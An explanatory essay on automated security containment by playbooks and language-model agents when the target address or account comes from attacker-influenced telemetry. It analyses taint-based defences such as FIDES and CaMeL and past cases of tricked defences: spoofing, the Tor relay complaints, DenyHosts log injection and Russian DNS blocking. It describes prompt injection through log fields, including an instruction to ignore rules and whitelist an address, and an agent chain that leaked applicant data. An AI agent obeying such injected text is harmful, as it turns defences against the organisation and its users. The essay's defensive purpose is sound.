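# Automated containment when the attacker's evidence names the target

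## What is containment, and where do its targets come from?

Containment is the stage of responding to a computer intrusion in which the defender cuts off the intruder, usually before anyone knows the full extent of the damage. It comes after detection and before clean-up, and is meant to gain time. An intruder who has taken over one machine normally tries to reach others from it, which defenders call lateral movement. A containment action closes that route by blocking a network address, isolating a machine or disabling an account.

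In larger organisations, a security operations centre (SOC) does this work. Elastic Security Labs' *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* defines a SOC as the team responsible for monitoring, detecting and responding to cyber threats. The team mostly sees intruders through telemetry, which is the logs, alerts and sensor records that the organisation's systems produce. A web server logs every request, and a login service logs every attempt, successful or not. An endpoint agent is a monitoring program that runs with high privileges on a laptop or server and reports which programs start and which addresses they contact. It also carries out the security team's commands, such as taking the machine off the network.

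Every containment action needs a target identifier, which is the IP address, domain, device ID or account name that the action applies to. The defender usually copies it from telemetry, much of which the attacker's activity produced.

### From playbooks to language-model agents

*Bounded Autonomy in the SOC* (Addington, 2026) divides the automation of this work into three generations: scripts in the 2000s, response playbooks from about 2015, and agents built on large language models from 2024. A playbook is a fixed sequence of conditions and steps. For example, if the login service records fifty failures from one address within a minute, the playbook blocks that address. A playbook works poorly in situations its author did not foresee, but the author decided in advance which field of the record would become the target.

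A language-model agent reads the records, decides what else to look up and calls tools, which are functions that search logs or trigger a response. It chooses the tool and fills in the arguments. In Addington's design, the agent must put its proposal into a short structured form, in which the target is one short string. One example has the action ISOLATE_HOST, the target 192.168.1.55, a justification (regular contact with an attacker's control server), a reference to the log entry that serves as evidence, and a plan for reversing the step.

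*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested defending agents against an attacking agent in practice networks. In one arrangement, a single defender had full administrative access to every virtual machine. Across the scenarios, the attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55 percent. But on one enterprise network, a smaller model detected the attacker ten times faster than a leading model did and still failed, because it never replaced the credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 hosts, as many as with no defender at all, even though no one had steered the defender into these mistakes.

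### The three containment actions

A defender blocks an address by giving a firewall, or the endpoint agents on many machines, a rule to drop traffic to and from an IP address, a range of addresses or a domain. Microsoft also does this inside the network. When a device that its product does not manage starts to behave maliciously, the product automatically contains the device's IP address. Blocking the wrong address cuts off whoever uses it, which may be a whole office sharing one address. Addresses also change hands, so a correct rule can become wrong within hours. Addington describes an agent that mistakes a Microsoft update server for a hostile one and stops security patches across the company. In another of his examples, an attacker is smuggling data through the company's DNS server, which translates names into addresses. The agent blocks the server, which stops nearly everything else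 along with the smuggling.

Isolating a host means ordering its endpoint agent to drop most of the host's network traffic. Microsoft keeps the isolated device connected to the required security services so that analysts can continue investigating, and it limits how long the isolation lasts. The identifier is normally a device ID, though some tools accept a host name or an IP address and use it to look up the machine, which can introduce another error. A wrong identifier cuts off a healthy machine and every service it provides. The harm is greatest when the rest of the network depends on that machine. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* lists domain controllers (the servers that check logins), DNS servers and DHCP servers, which hand out addresses. Attackers seek these out, and isolating them may disrupt the business. Microsoft responded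 by blocking only the traffic that the attack uses on such machines.

When an identity service disables an account, new logins fail, but an open session can survive because the browser or application holds a token proving an earlier login. The Kanati system from the security firm Pondurance therefore also ends the user's active sessions and revokes the tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026). It can also force the user to enrol again in multi-factor authentication, or suspend the account until an analyst has reviewed the case. The account name identifies the target. If the name is wrong, an employee loses a morning's work, or every job that depends on a service account (one that programs use rather than people) stops. Microsoft offers a milder version, which leaves the account active in the identity system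 and has the endpoint agents on protected machines restrict its use.

Microsoft states that the customer's security team can undo every automatic action. The team can turn an account back on, but that doesn't undo the failure of a backup that should have run while the account was off.

### How far products now act without a person

Automatic containment predates language models. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology firm Dariel, points out that firewalls have long blocked traffic by themselves and that playbooks have run for years. Language models add the ability to gather evidence from several sources and choose between actions. He would let the system take narrow, reversible steps, such as isolating one laptop, with little or no approval, and would give it less authority as its actions have wider effects or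 become harder to reverse.

Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, a feature of its Defender security products, already runs unattended. It combines signals from devices, accounts, email and applications into one incident, identifies the assets that the attacker controls, and contains them. Administrators can set a group of devices to a "Semi" level, at which some or all repairs wait for approval, but Microsoft notes that attack disruption still triggers without approval. To exclude a group, the customer has to set it to no automated response. Customers can also exclude individual accounts and addresses, though Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it. Opting out altogether requires a support request.

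Microsoft reports a confidence of 99 percent or higher in these containment actions, meaning the precision of its detectors on real production data. If that figure is right, at most about one detection in a hundred is a false alarm. Slankamenac similarly suggests that a company might accept one or two percent of automatic actions as mistakes to reverse by hand. But both figures describe ordinary incidents, and presumably few of those involved an intruder trying to turn the containment against the customer. The same error rate is much less reassuring when an attacker can choose where the errors occur than when they occur at random.

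Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026) reports the company's claim that its agent contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in under two minutes on average, and in 21 seconds at best. SentinelOne's Purple AI now investigates alerts, reaches verdicts and executes responses within limits the customer sets, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with governed AI* (2026). SentinelOne counts more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, not all of which end in containment.

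People still have a say over the larger steps. Microsoft announced a set of security agents called Perception in November 2026. Its playbooks can start by themselves, but security teams must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*. A related feature, vulnerability shielding, temporarily restricts systems that still lack a patch. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* says that an administrator must approve the preventive restrictions. During an active attack, the software applies controls by itself. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) says that the feature is in preview and on by default. Automatic controls can respond outside office hours, but they also remove human approval when the attacker is contributing most to the telemetry.

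The guide *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents* sets out five levels of autonomy, from a person doing all the work to an AI acting while a person audits. Where the AI reads untrusted content, the guide advises either tighter guardrails or a person's approval for costly or hard-to-undo actions. It gives disabling an account as an example of a change that the AI can undo on its own, which may be true of a trainee's account but not of the one that runs the backups.

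### One incident, three records

Suppose that a company has 4,096 machines. Its office computers reach its servers through a network gateway at 192.0.2.1, and their traffic arrives bearing the gateway's address. One of the servers, WEB-12, runs the public website. A service account, svc-backup, copies the company's data to storage every night. An attacker at 203.0.113.7 is trying to get in and has left three records, shortened here to the fields that matter:

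```
A  web request     server=WEB-12       peer=203.0.113.7    forwarded_for=192.0.2.1
B  failed login    account=svc-backup  source=203.0.113.7  attempts=50
C  endpoint alert  device_id=WEB-12    process=update.exe  remote=203.0.113.7
```

Record A contains two addresses. The server took the peer address from the network connection. The forwarded_for value comes from a header, which is text inside the request where a proxy is supposed to record the original visitor's address. Anyone who sends a request can write anything there. Some of the company's other servers do sit behind a proxy, so the company's playbook blocks whatever address it finds in forwarded_for. In this record, the attacker has entered the gateway's address.

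In record B, the login service copied the account name from the login attempt. The attacker did not need the password and only had to know that an account with that name existed. In record C, the endpoint agent attached to the alert a device ID it had received when the company enrolled the machine. The attacker chose the malicious program's name and which server to break into, but did not type the ID.

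| Record | Value used as target | Who supplied it | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | forwarded_for: 192.0.2.1 | The attacker, in the request | Block the address | Office staff lose the servers |
| B | account: svc-backup | The attacker, at the login prompt | Disable the account | Backups stop |
| C | device_id: WEB-12 | The endpoint agent | Isolate the host | The website goes down and the attacker loses the machine |

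Cloud telemetry contains the same mixture, and Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, call it "partly adversary authored". The provider records file names, request parameters and the client software's description of itself as the client supplies them. Other fields come from the provider's own systems. Their prototype investigates activity around a decoy storage area and groups events into sessions using only the provider-derived fields. It does not yet protect its language model from the client's text, and they consider that protection necessary before production use.

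### Whether to act, and on what

An attacker can influence both whether the defender acts and what the action targets. The three records combine these influences differently. In record C, the attacker's program set off the alarm, but the defender isolates a machine that the attacker really holds. In record A, the alarm may be fully justified and the target still wrong. In record B, the attacker controls both, since fifty bad passwords trigger the playbook and the name entered with them determines the victim.

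Defenders can't eliminate attackers' influence over whether to act, because a system that ignored everything attackers do would never contain one. Attackers' influence over the target is easier to reduce. If the playbook in record A used the peer address, the same alarm would lead to a block on 203.0.113.7. Containment can still do harm when the device ID is accurate. Someone who wants the website offline could plant obvious malware on WEB-12 to get the company to isolate its own server.

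### Labels, provenance, endorsement and prompt injection

Software can track where a value came from by attaching an integrity label, or taint, which records whether an untrusted party could have influenced the value. Anything derived from the value inherits the label. The name svc-backup in record B would be labeled untrusted, as would a command containing the name or a language model's summary of the record.

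Provenance is a fuller history of where a value came from and what handled it on the way. Addington's system tags each log field with its source, its field name and a signature. In record A, provenance can distinguish the address the server observed from the one the client wrote, whereas a simple label might mark both as untrusted.

Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to treat an untrusted value as trusted for a stated use. For example, an analyst might check that 203.0.113.7 belongs to no customer or partner and then approve it for a one-hour block at the outer firewall. The address still came from the attacker's traffic, but the analyst has taken responsibility for this use of it and no other.

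Prompt injection is text placed in data so that a language model reading it follows the text as an instruction. In Addington's example, the attacker uses the User-Agent field, where a web browser identifies itself, to tell the model to ignore its rules and whitelist the attacker's address. An ordinary playbook would store that line as an odd browser name, but a language model receives both records and instructions as text and may obey it. This weakens the reassurance in record C, because the attacker chose the program's name, and a name can contain an instruction to isolate another machine.

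A strict taint policy refuses any consequential action whose decision or arguments carry an untrusted label. It would stop the company from blocking 203.0.113.7, because the company knows that address only from the attacker's traffic. Without such a policy, anyone who can send WEB-12 a forged header can make the company block 192.0.2.1 and cut off its own staff.

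## Why does a strict taint policy forbid necessary containment?

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise version of the strict taint policy in FIDES, a design by Microsoft researchers for language-model agents. Each value has an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. A value derived from several others gets the join (⊔) of their labels, which is T if all of them are T and U otherwise.

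The decision to call a tool has a label too, which depends on what the model had read when it proposed the call. FIDES runs a consequential call only if

```
label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ ... ⊔ label(argument n) = T
```

A strict taint policy blocks a call if any of its arguments is untrusted, or if the conversation that led to it includes an untrusted document. Costa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email and sends the summary to the user's manager. If one message contains an instruction to forward mail to an outsider, reading it taints the conversation, and the assistant can no longer send anything to an external address. The rule fits this case well because the user knew from the start who should receive the summary, but a defender usually doesn't know whom to block until the attack has begun.

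### Blocking 203.0.113.7 under the rule

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to block whichever address is attacking WEB-12. The agent has to read record A, which contains the peer address 203.0.113.7 and the forwarded_for value 192.0.2.1. The company labels both values U because the attacker determined the peer address by choosing where to connect from and typed the forwarded_for value.

| Step | Label of the new item | Label of the conversation |
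|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks for the block | T | T |
| The agent reads record A | U | T ⊔ U = U |
| The model proposes block_ip(203.0.113.7) | Call U, argument U | U |
| FIDES computes U ⊔ U = U | Not T, so the block does not run | U |

FIDES does not check whether 203.0.113.7 is the right address. A more detailed label wouldn't help. Costa and colleagues describe a label that lists everyone who could have written a value, and the join of two labels is the union of their lists. The label on the peer address would list the web server and the attacker, and the label on anything the agent computed from that address would still include the attacker.

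### Hiding the address from the planner

In the steps above, the call and its argument are both untrusted. FIDES can repair the first. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner, the model that chooses the next action, only the variable's name. The planner can then write

```
1  read_log(server="WEB-12")
2  block_ip(address=#read_log_0.peer)
```

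without seeing the address or anything else in the record. An instruction hidden in the browser name can't reach the planner, so the conversation stays T and the decision to call block_ip is T as well. But just before the call, FIDES replaces the variable's name with its contents, and the contents keep their own label. The firewall tool would receive 203.0.113.7 marked U. The join is T ⊔ U = U, and FIDES still refuses.

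Passing the record through a second model doesn't make the address trusted either. In FIDES, a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools, and its answer takes on the label of what it read. *SPA* (2026), which describes a similar system for agents that keep data between requests, explains that without this rule an attacker could pass content through the quarantined model and get a trusted value out.

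Variables are still useful when a tool has several arguments. For a message, FIDES can require a trusted recipient and accept untrusted text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) builds on FIDES and lets each tool's policy specify which arguments need to be trusted. This works for messages because the dangerous argument, the recipient, is separate from the untrusted text. In block_ip they are the same argument, because the address is the evidence and also determines who loses access.

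### Checking only how the call came about

Costa and colleagues also discuss an informal policy, P*. Under P*, a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. The arguments may be untrusted as long as the planner did not read them. The two-line plan above satisfies P*, so the company can block 203.0.113.7.

Now suppose the plan uses forwarded_for, as the company's playbook does. The planner again receives only a variable name, so P* again permits the call, and the firewall blocks the gateway.

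| Value in the chosen field | Strict rule | P* |
|---|---|---|
| 203.0.113.7, the attacker | Refuses | Allows |
| 192.0.2.1, the gateway | Refuses | Allows |

Neither policy distinguishes the two rows, because the labels record where a value came from and both values came from the attacker's request. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), which is about agents that can trigger a security system's responses directly, warns that acting on a target chosen under an attacker's influence can make the defender cause its own outage.

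Costa and colleagues acknowledge the gap in P*. In their example, an email causes the quarantined model to return an empty summary, which the agent then sends. They suggest requiring trusted arguments where this matters, but for containment that means returning to the strict rule, which refuses the action.

The gap also limits what their test results show. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, the researchers counted no successful attacks against FIDES with its policies switched on. But those policies did not check tool arguments, and the researchers did not count attacks that changed a piece of text without changing the planner's course or leaking confidential data. Replacing one IP address with another would be such an attack. The result is good evidence that FIDES stops injected instructions from adding actions, but little evidence about whether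 an attacker could choose the target of an action the planner already intended.

### Can the agent plan containment before it sees the evidence?

P* works only if the planner can do its job without reading the untrusted data. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls and a single final response would solve it for every possible initial state of the data. If ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data is d, ignoring queries to the model, the condition is

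```
⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅      (the intersection is over every possible d)
```

Otherwise the task is data dependent. In their examples, a call that refers to a variable counts as the same call whatever the variable holds. "Send my three latest emails to this colleague" is therefore data independent, although the emails differ from day to day. "Create a calendar event if one of my emails asks for a meeting" is data dependent, because the planner must learn something about the emails before deciding whether to create the event.

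Containment tasks can be data independent or data dependent. "Block the peer address in the latest alert" is data independent, as is almost any playbook that copies a fixed field into a fixed action. Even if the address appears in free text, the quarantined model can extract it into a variable, and the plan stays the same for every alert. "Investigate this alert and contain the attacker if there is one" is data dependent. The right response might be to isolate WEB-12, disable svc-backup or do nothing, and the planner cannot choose without learning what the evidence contains.

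This second kind of task is the main reason to use a language-model agent instead of a playbook, and here even P* forbids the containment. Once the planner reads the log, its context is U, and so is every later decision to call a tool. FIDES has an optional exception for answers with very few possible values, such as yes or no, but it doesn't cover an IPv4 address, which has more than four billion possible values. So a company that adopts P* can automate its existing playbooks, though the risk to the gateway remains, but it cannot let an agent investigate freely and then act.

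### CaMeL's plan and its tool policies

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the choice of actions from the handling of data more sharply. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does not read the untrusted data. A quarantined model without tools extracts values from that data when the program asks for them. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches to each value a record of its sources and of who may read it. For WEB-12, the program might be:

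```
alert = get_alert("WEB-12")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the attacker's address", alert)
if address != "none":
    block_ip(address)
```

The attacker's text can affect which branch of the if statement runs, but it cannot add a line that disables svc-backup. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity, in which untrusted data may select among the branches already in the plan but cannot introduce new ones. Control-flow integrity does not protect the address, because malicious content can still shape what the quarantined model returns, and therefore the arguments of the planned calls (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026).

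CaMeL checks arguments with a policy for each tool, a Python function that runs when the tool is called. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their recorded sources, and either permits the call or refuses it with a reason. One policy that Nikolaou and colleagues describe lets an agent change a password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. The user can easily meet that condition by typing the new password into the request, but an analyst who asks for protection against an attack that is still unfolding can't type in the attacker's address.

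So CaMeL doesn't settle the conflict, and leaves it to whoever writes the policy for block_ip. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one. They added a checker that examines the whole plan before it runs, and tested it on a simulated security operations centre with seven rules. One says "Do not block untrusted IP". In their logical notation it reads

```
AG(call_block_ip ⇒ ¬ip_tainted)
```

which means that, at every point on every path through the plan, a call to block_ip must have an untainted address. Both their checker and a simplified version of CaMeL caught a plan that passed a tainted address to the firewall. But the safe plan in the same experiment never blocks an address at all. It isolates a host, workstation-17, and in the version where a model wrote the plan, the user's request already named that host. The experiment therefore shows that the rule stops a bad block. It doesn't show that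 a defender who follows the rule can still make a good one.

*PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of autonomous defence agents, proposes nearly the opposite rule. When its evidence check is on, an action must name something that appears in the session's telemetry. This stops the model from inventing a target, which a taint rule might not do. But it would also accept 192.0.2.1, because the attacker has put that address into the telemetry. A target that the agent learned only from the attack cannot satisfy both rules.

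A programmer might try to get around the taint rule by writing the addresses into the plan beforehand:

```
if address == "203.0.113.7":
    block_ip("203.0.113.7")
```

With one such pair of lines for every possible address, the argument would always be a constant from the trusted program, but the attacker would still choose the target by controlling which condition came true. *SPA* prevents this by adding the condition's label to every call that depends on it, so the block is untrusted again.

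### Why better tracking cannot remove the conflict

The difficulty follows from a property called noninterference, not from the design of FIDES or CaMeL. In its integrity form, noninterference requires that untrusted data have no influence on trusted data. Applied to containment, it would mean that nothing the attacker does can change what the defence does.

Let t stand for everything trusted, such as the analyst's request and the company's configuration. Let a stand for everything the attacker controls, including the address the attack comes from. Let B(t, a) be the address that the automation blocks. For any two attacks a₁ and a₂, noninterference requires

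```
B(t, a₁) = B(t, a₂)
```

Let a₁ be an attack from 203.0.113.7 and a₂ the same attack from 198.51.100.20. A defender who wants to block the source needs B(t, a₁) to be 203.0.113.7 and B(t, a₂) to be 198.51.100.20. The two addresses differ, so no system can both block the source and satisfy the policy, however carefully it tracks its data. The argument applies even to a ten-line script. If the system contains a language model whose answers vary at random, the policy applies to the probabilities of its answers instead, and the contradiction remains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a probabilistic version of the policy's requirement for its programming language for agents.

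Some defences don't vary with the attack. A firewall that admits only a fixed list of known addresses treats both attackers alike, because neither is on the list. This works well for the backup storage, which has few legitimate users, but not for a public website, whose visitors the company can't list in advance. The other constant responses are to block everyone all the time or to block nobody. Even waiting for an attack before acting violates noninterference, because the defence's behaviour then depends on whether the attacker is active.

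Information-flow researchers have long accepted that programs need exceptions to strict flow rules. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (2021) calls noninterference too restrictive and says that endorsement exists to violate it, but that explicit endorsement should be the only way to do so. The same standard makes sense for containment, where the company has to let some attacker-influenced values reach the firewall and should be able to point to where it decided to allow each one.

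An exception to the taint policy may happen by accident when one agent passes tainted text to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database did not affect the first two agents. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. In the same way, a security team's triage agent could pass "block 192.0.2.1" to a response agent, and the command would lose its taint label without anyone having endorsed it.

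A weaker requirement than noninterference might separate the influence a defender wants from the influence an attacker shouldn't have. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, observe that an agent often cannot isolate untrusted data from its reasoning because the data is the evidence for its judgement. If q is the request, d the data and δ a change that leaves the correct answer unaltered, they ask only that

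```
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)
```

where J is the agent's decision. When the attack moves to 198.51.100.20, the correct answer changes, and the decision may change with it. When the attacker forges a forwarded_for header on a request to WEB-12, the source of the attack stays the same, so the decision should too. This describes what the company wants much better than noninterference does. But someone has to know the correct answer to say which changes are irrelevant, and Qu and colleagues say that no current technique guarantees the property.

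A taint label records only that the attacker influenced a value, so it cannot show whether that value supports a block. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, and note that a tool's output can influence a decision without supporting it. Both addresses in record A would influence a block, but only the peer address is evidence of where the request came from.

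### Would a person or a trusted sensor solve it?

FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted. If the analyst opens record A and types "block 203.0.113.7", the argument is labelled T and the block goes ahead, even though the analyst copied the address from the same record that the agent was not allowed to use. The address still came from the attacker's connection, but it lost its original label because FIDES does not track where the analyst got it. If an analyst in a hurry copies the forwarded_for address instead, that argument will also be labelled T, and the gateway will be blocked.

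An analyst can add information that the attacker did not supply, such as the fact that 192.0.2.1 is the company's own gateway. This helps, but the policy still needs a controlled exception, and the analyst becomes that exception. What the analyst approves also matters. Kolluri and colleagues distinguish approving one call from endorsing the data behind it. In their example, a user endorses an email containing ten tasks, and the agent then carries out all ten without asking again. An analyst who endorsed all of record A in this way would make both addresses trusted, including the forged one.

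The company might instead declare its sensors trustworthy and label their records T. Costa and colleagues allow for such labels, and mention email senders authenticated by a mail server and tamper-proof timestamps. But a sensor can accurately record a deceptive value, as with the client-supplied fields in the cloud logs that Manivannan and Alharthi describe. In record B, the login service is accurate, since someone did type svc-backup fifty times.

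The labels could go on individual fields, with the peer address trusted and forwarded_for untrusted. This would help with record A, but it is already a form of endorsement, since the attacker still decides where to connect from. A trusted label also doesn't mean that the value is a suitable target. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports 50 attacks in which the agent used a trusted value that the user had never asked it to use, and a check based on provenance alone let all 50 through.

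Finally, suppose the attacker takes over a laptop in the office and attacks WEB-12 from there without forging a header. The laptop's traffic passes through the gateway, so WEB-12 correctly records 192.0.2.1 as the peer address. If the company has labelled that field T, the strict rule permits blocking that address, and the office staff lose access to their servers.

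## How have attackers steered automatic defences?

Intrusion detection systems watch network traffic for patterns that match known attacks. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) noted that most commercial systems could also respond automatically, for example by closing a suspicious connection or telling a router to drop all traffic from an address. They warned that an attacker could trigger these responses against legitimate users.

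Since then, attackers and researchers have turned many kinds of automatic defence against their owners, sometimes by supplying a false address and sometimes by getting the defence to treat harmless data as an attack.

### Forged source addresses

Every packet on the internet carries a source address, which the sending computer fills in. An attacker at 203.0.113.7 can write 192.0.2.1, the address of the company's gateway. Unless a network along the way checks the source address, the packet appears to come from the gateway. Any reply goes to the gateway, so the attacker never sees it, but many attacks don't need a reply. Ptacek and Newsham's examples include ping floods, floods of connection requests and storms of UDP packets (UDP sends data without first setting up a connection).

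If the company's detection system responds by filtering the source address, the attacker decides who gets cut off. Ptacek and Newsham point out that the attacker could choose the network's own DNS servers. That would cause the same outage that Addington's agent causes by mistake.

TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic and remote logins, is harder to forge because each connection begins with a three-way handshake. The client asks to connect, the server sends a number to the address in the request, and the client has to acknowledge that number before the server accepts any data. Someone who forged the address doesn't receive the number and, on a modern system, would have to guess it from about four billion possibilities.

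This protects only a detection system that checks whether the handshake took place. Ptacek and Newsham tested four products by sending the text of a known attack on web servers without any handshake. The target computer would have ignored the text, so a correct detection system should not have raised an alarm. RealSecure and NFR raised one, while NetRanger and SessionWall-3 did not. The researchers recorded only alarms, not whether a product then blocked the forged address. NetRanger, the product for which they described blocking at the router as a major feature, was one of the two that raised no alarm. The test is therefore good evidence that some products accepted forged TCP traffic as real, but weaker evidence that they would have blocked anyone because of it. UDP has no handshake to check, so the argument there doesn't depend on this test.

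The damage an attacker can cause depends on how the system responds. An attacker can trick a system that only closes suspicious connections into closing a legitimate one, but can't easily use it to disrupt the whole network. A system that changes the router's filters can cut off everything at an address. Routers also have room for a limited number of filters, so an attacker could fill them with forged addresses and leave no room to block a real one.

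Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some attacks may never justify an automatic countermeasure, because anyone can carry them out from a forged address without seeing the replies. For other attacks, they thought it safe to react only if the system processes network traffic very reliably. The company could also have its outer router drop any packet that arrives from the internet with one of the company's own addresses as its source. That would protect the gateway from an outside forger, but it would not protect a customer or supplier whose address the attacker forges.

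### The complaints against Tor relays

In late 2024, someone used forged addresses to attack Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' servers, called relays. The defence involved several organisations, and the victims' hosting providers carried out the containment.

The attack on Tor began on 20 October, according to SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network*. CyberInsider's *Tor Relays Targeted in IP Spoofing Campaign Causing Widespread Disruptions* reports the leading explanation, which came from Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders. In his account, the attacker sent connection requests to many unrelated machines, aimed at the port for SSH, a protocol for logging in to a computer remotely. Each request carried the address of a Tor relay as its source. Automatic systems on the receiving networks treated the requests as scans by the relays and sent abuse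 complaints to the companies that hosted the relays. Some of those companies took relays offline.

Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship Attack against the Tor network* (2024) describes notices sent to relay operators, many of them at the hosting company Hetzner, alleging large numbers of failed SSH logins. Most of the relays had sent no SSH traffic, and a relay that only passes traffic along inside Tor doesn't need to send any. If Dingledine's explanation is right, the notices also overstated the evidence, because a forged connection request never reaches the login prompt and so can't produce a failed login.

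Operators had evidence of the forgery. The scanned machines had replied to the forged address in each packet, so relays were receiving small numbers of answers to connections they had never opened. A hosting provider is also well placed to check what its customer's server sends. Cybersecurity Help's *IP spoofing attack targets Tor network, triggers relay shutdowns* quotes the Tor Project's complaint that a refusal to investigate had made the attack worse, and that much of the reporting came from one service.

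The losses were small. Tor Project's *Arti, Rdsys, Tor network health* (2024) says that the attack temporarily took a few relays offline, took up many operators' time and caused them worry. In *Defending the Tor network*, gus (2024), who leads the project's community team, reported no effect on Tor's users. With help from the security firm GreyNoise and others, the Tor community traced the source of the packets, which was shut down on 7 November.

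That stopped this attacker but did not change how hosting providers handle complaints. In the mailing-list thread *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22*, one participant warned operators to expect several more days of mistaken complaints because providers were still working through old ones. The participant also asked operators to watch for a variation of the attack.

### Text that a log reader mistakes for a record

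A completed handshake gives the server an address that can at least receive replies, but a defence can still read a different address from the log. DenyHosts, BlockHosts and fail2ban are free programs that protect servers from password guessing by counting the failed logins recorded for each address and blocking any address with too many. In June 2007, Cid (2007) announced on a security mailing list that an outsider could make all three block the wrong address.

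Cid's *Log injection* (2007) explains how. The servers wrote their logs as lines of ordinary text, and some of that text came from the client. An SSH client, for example, begins by identifying the version of its software. If the server couldn't understand what it received, it wrote a line with this layout:

```
fixed warning   'text sent by the client'   from   address of the connection
```

DenyHosts was looking for a different message, also containing an address, which the server writes when it refuses a user who doesn't belong to a permitted group. DenyHosts searched for this message anywhere in the line and didn't check that the line ended where the message should. Cid therefore replaced his software version with an imitation of the refusal message, containing an address of his choice. The server accurately recorded his text between the quotation marks and his real address after them,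 but DenyHosts blocked the address between the quotation marks.

Under the default settings, he had to do this five times, but he didn't need a password, an account or a forged packet. He could also replace the address with the word that the block list uses for every address. DenyHosts copied the word into the list, and the server refused all new SSH connections. Cid said in his announcement that this got past the tools' lists of addresses never to block, presumably because the word didn't match any address on them.

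Cid demonstrated the lockout on test machines and did not name any victims. He also wrote OSSEC, a competing program, and said openly that it did not have these flaws. But his account includes the faulty search patterns and the resulting block lists, so readers could check the flaws themselves.

Adding one character to DenyHosts' search pattern fixed the flaw by requiring the line to end straight after the refusal message. The forged line no longer matched because it continued with a quotation mark and Cid's real address. When Cid published, the developers of fail2ban and BlockHosts had already released repairs, but DenyHosts had no official one. Repairs took time to reach users. In February 2008, *Denyhosts remote log injection vulnerability* (Borromini, 2008) was still reporting the flaw to the developers of Arch Linux, an operating system that distributed DenyHosts.

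Ormandy (2007) responded to the announcement by saying that he had reported similar attacks the year before and considered the tools fundamentally flawed. Cid answered that the earlier attacks had put the false address in the username, and that fail2ban and DenyHosts had since fixed this. His own attack used another kind of log message. This rather supports Ormandy's view, because fixing how the programs handled one message had left them open to the same trick in another.

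A login service can avoid the confusion by storing the client's text and the client's address in separate fields, as in record B. But the attacker still chooses the account name, and with a list of staff names could lock out much of the company.

### A blocked domain pointed at someone else

Defenders can also get a false target from a DNS lookup, because whoever controls a domain decides which IP addresses DNS returns for it. If a defender tries to block a malicious domain by looking up its IP addresses, the attacker can choose which addresses get blocked.

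This happened to internet providers in Russia in 2017. The state regulator, Roskomnadzor, kept a registry of sites that providers had to block. The law did not specify a method, and many providers blocked every address linked to a banned domain, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

The owner of one banned domain exploited this by listing other organisations' addresses in its DNS settings. *Digital Guerrillas Bring Down Russian State Censor's Website* (Global Voices, 2017) reports that providers then blocked many other sites, including the state broadcaster Channel One and the messaging service Telegram. According to the article, the owner had also added addresses belonging to Facebook, the social network VKontakte and Russian Railways. Providers that followed the false records cut off their own customers from those services.

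Roskomnadzor already knew about the weakness and had told providers to take the addresses from its registry, not from the banned sites. But since 2015 it had also run an automatic system, the Inspector, that checked whether banned sites were unreachable, and providers could be fined for any site that remained available. Filipp Kulin, the director of a hosting company, said that several providers had therefore started checking the addresses by hand, and that this was how the false ones got onto their block lists. A person who looks up a domain gets the same answer as a program, so doing this step by hand gave no protection.

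In mid-May, the owner of another domain had added the Inspector's address. Global Voices says that Roskomnadzor responded with a letter asking providers to remove the Inspector's addresses from their block lists. Around the start of June, it sent a similar letter about VKontakte and the search company Yandex. Both letters came after the damage and protected only the organisations named in them.

An attacker who didn't already own a banned site could buy a banned domain, because some domains on the registry had lapsed. Instructions for buying these domains and linking them to government addresses spread on social networks. The registry entry still identified the domain correctly, but the domain now had a new owner and destination.

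Blocking the domain by name would have avoided this problem. The company can do the same by having its DNS server refuse to resolve a malicious domain, so the attacker gains nothing by pointing the domain at 192.0.2.1. An intruder's program could still contact an address without looking up a name, which is one reason defenders also want to block addresses.

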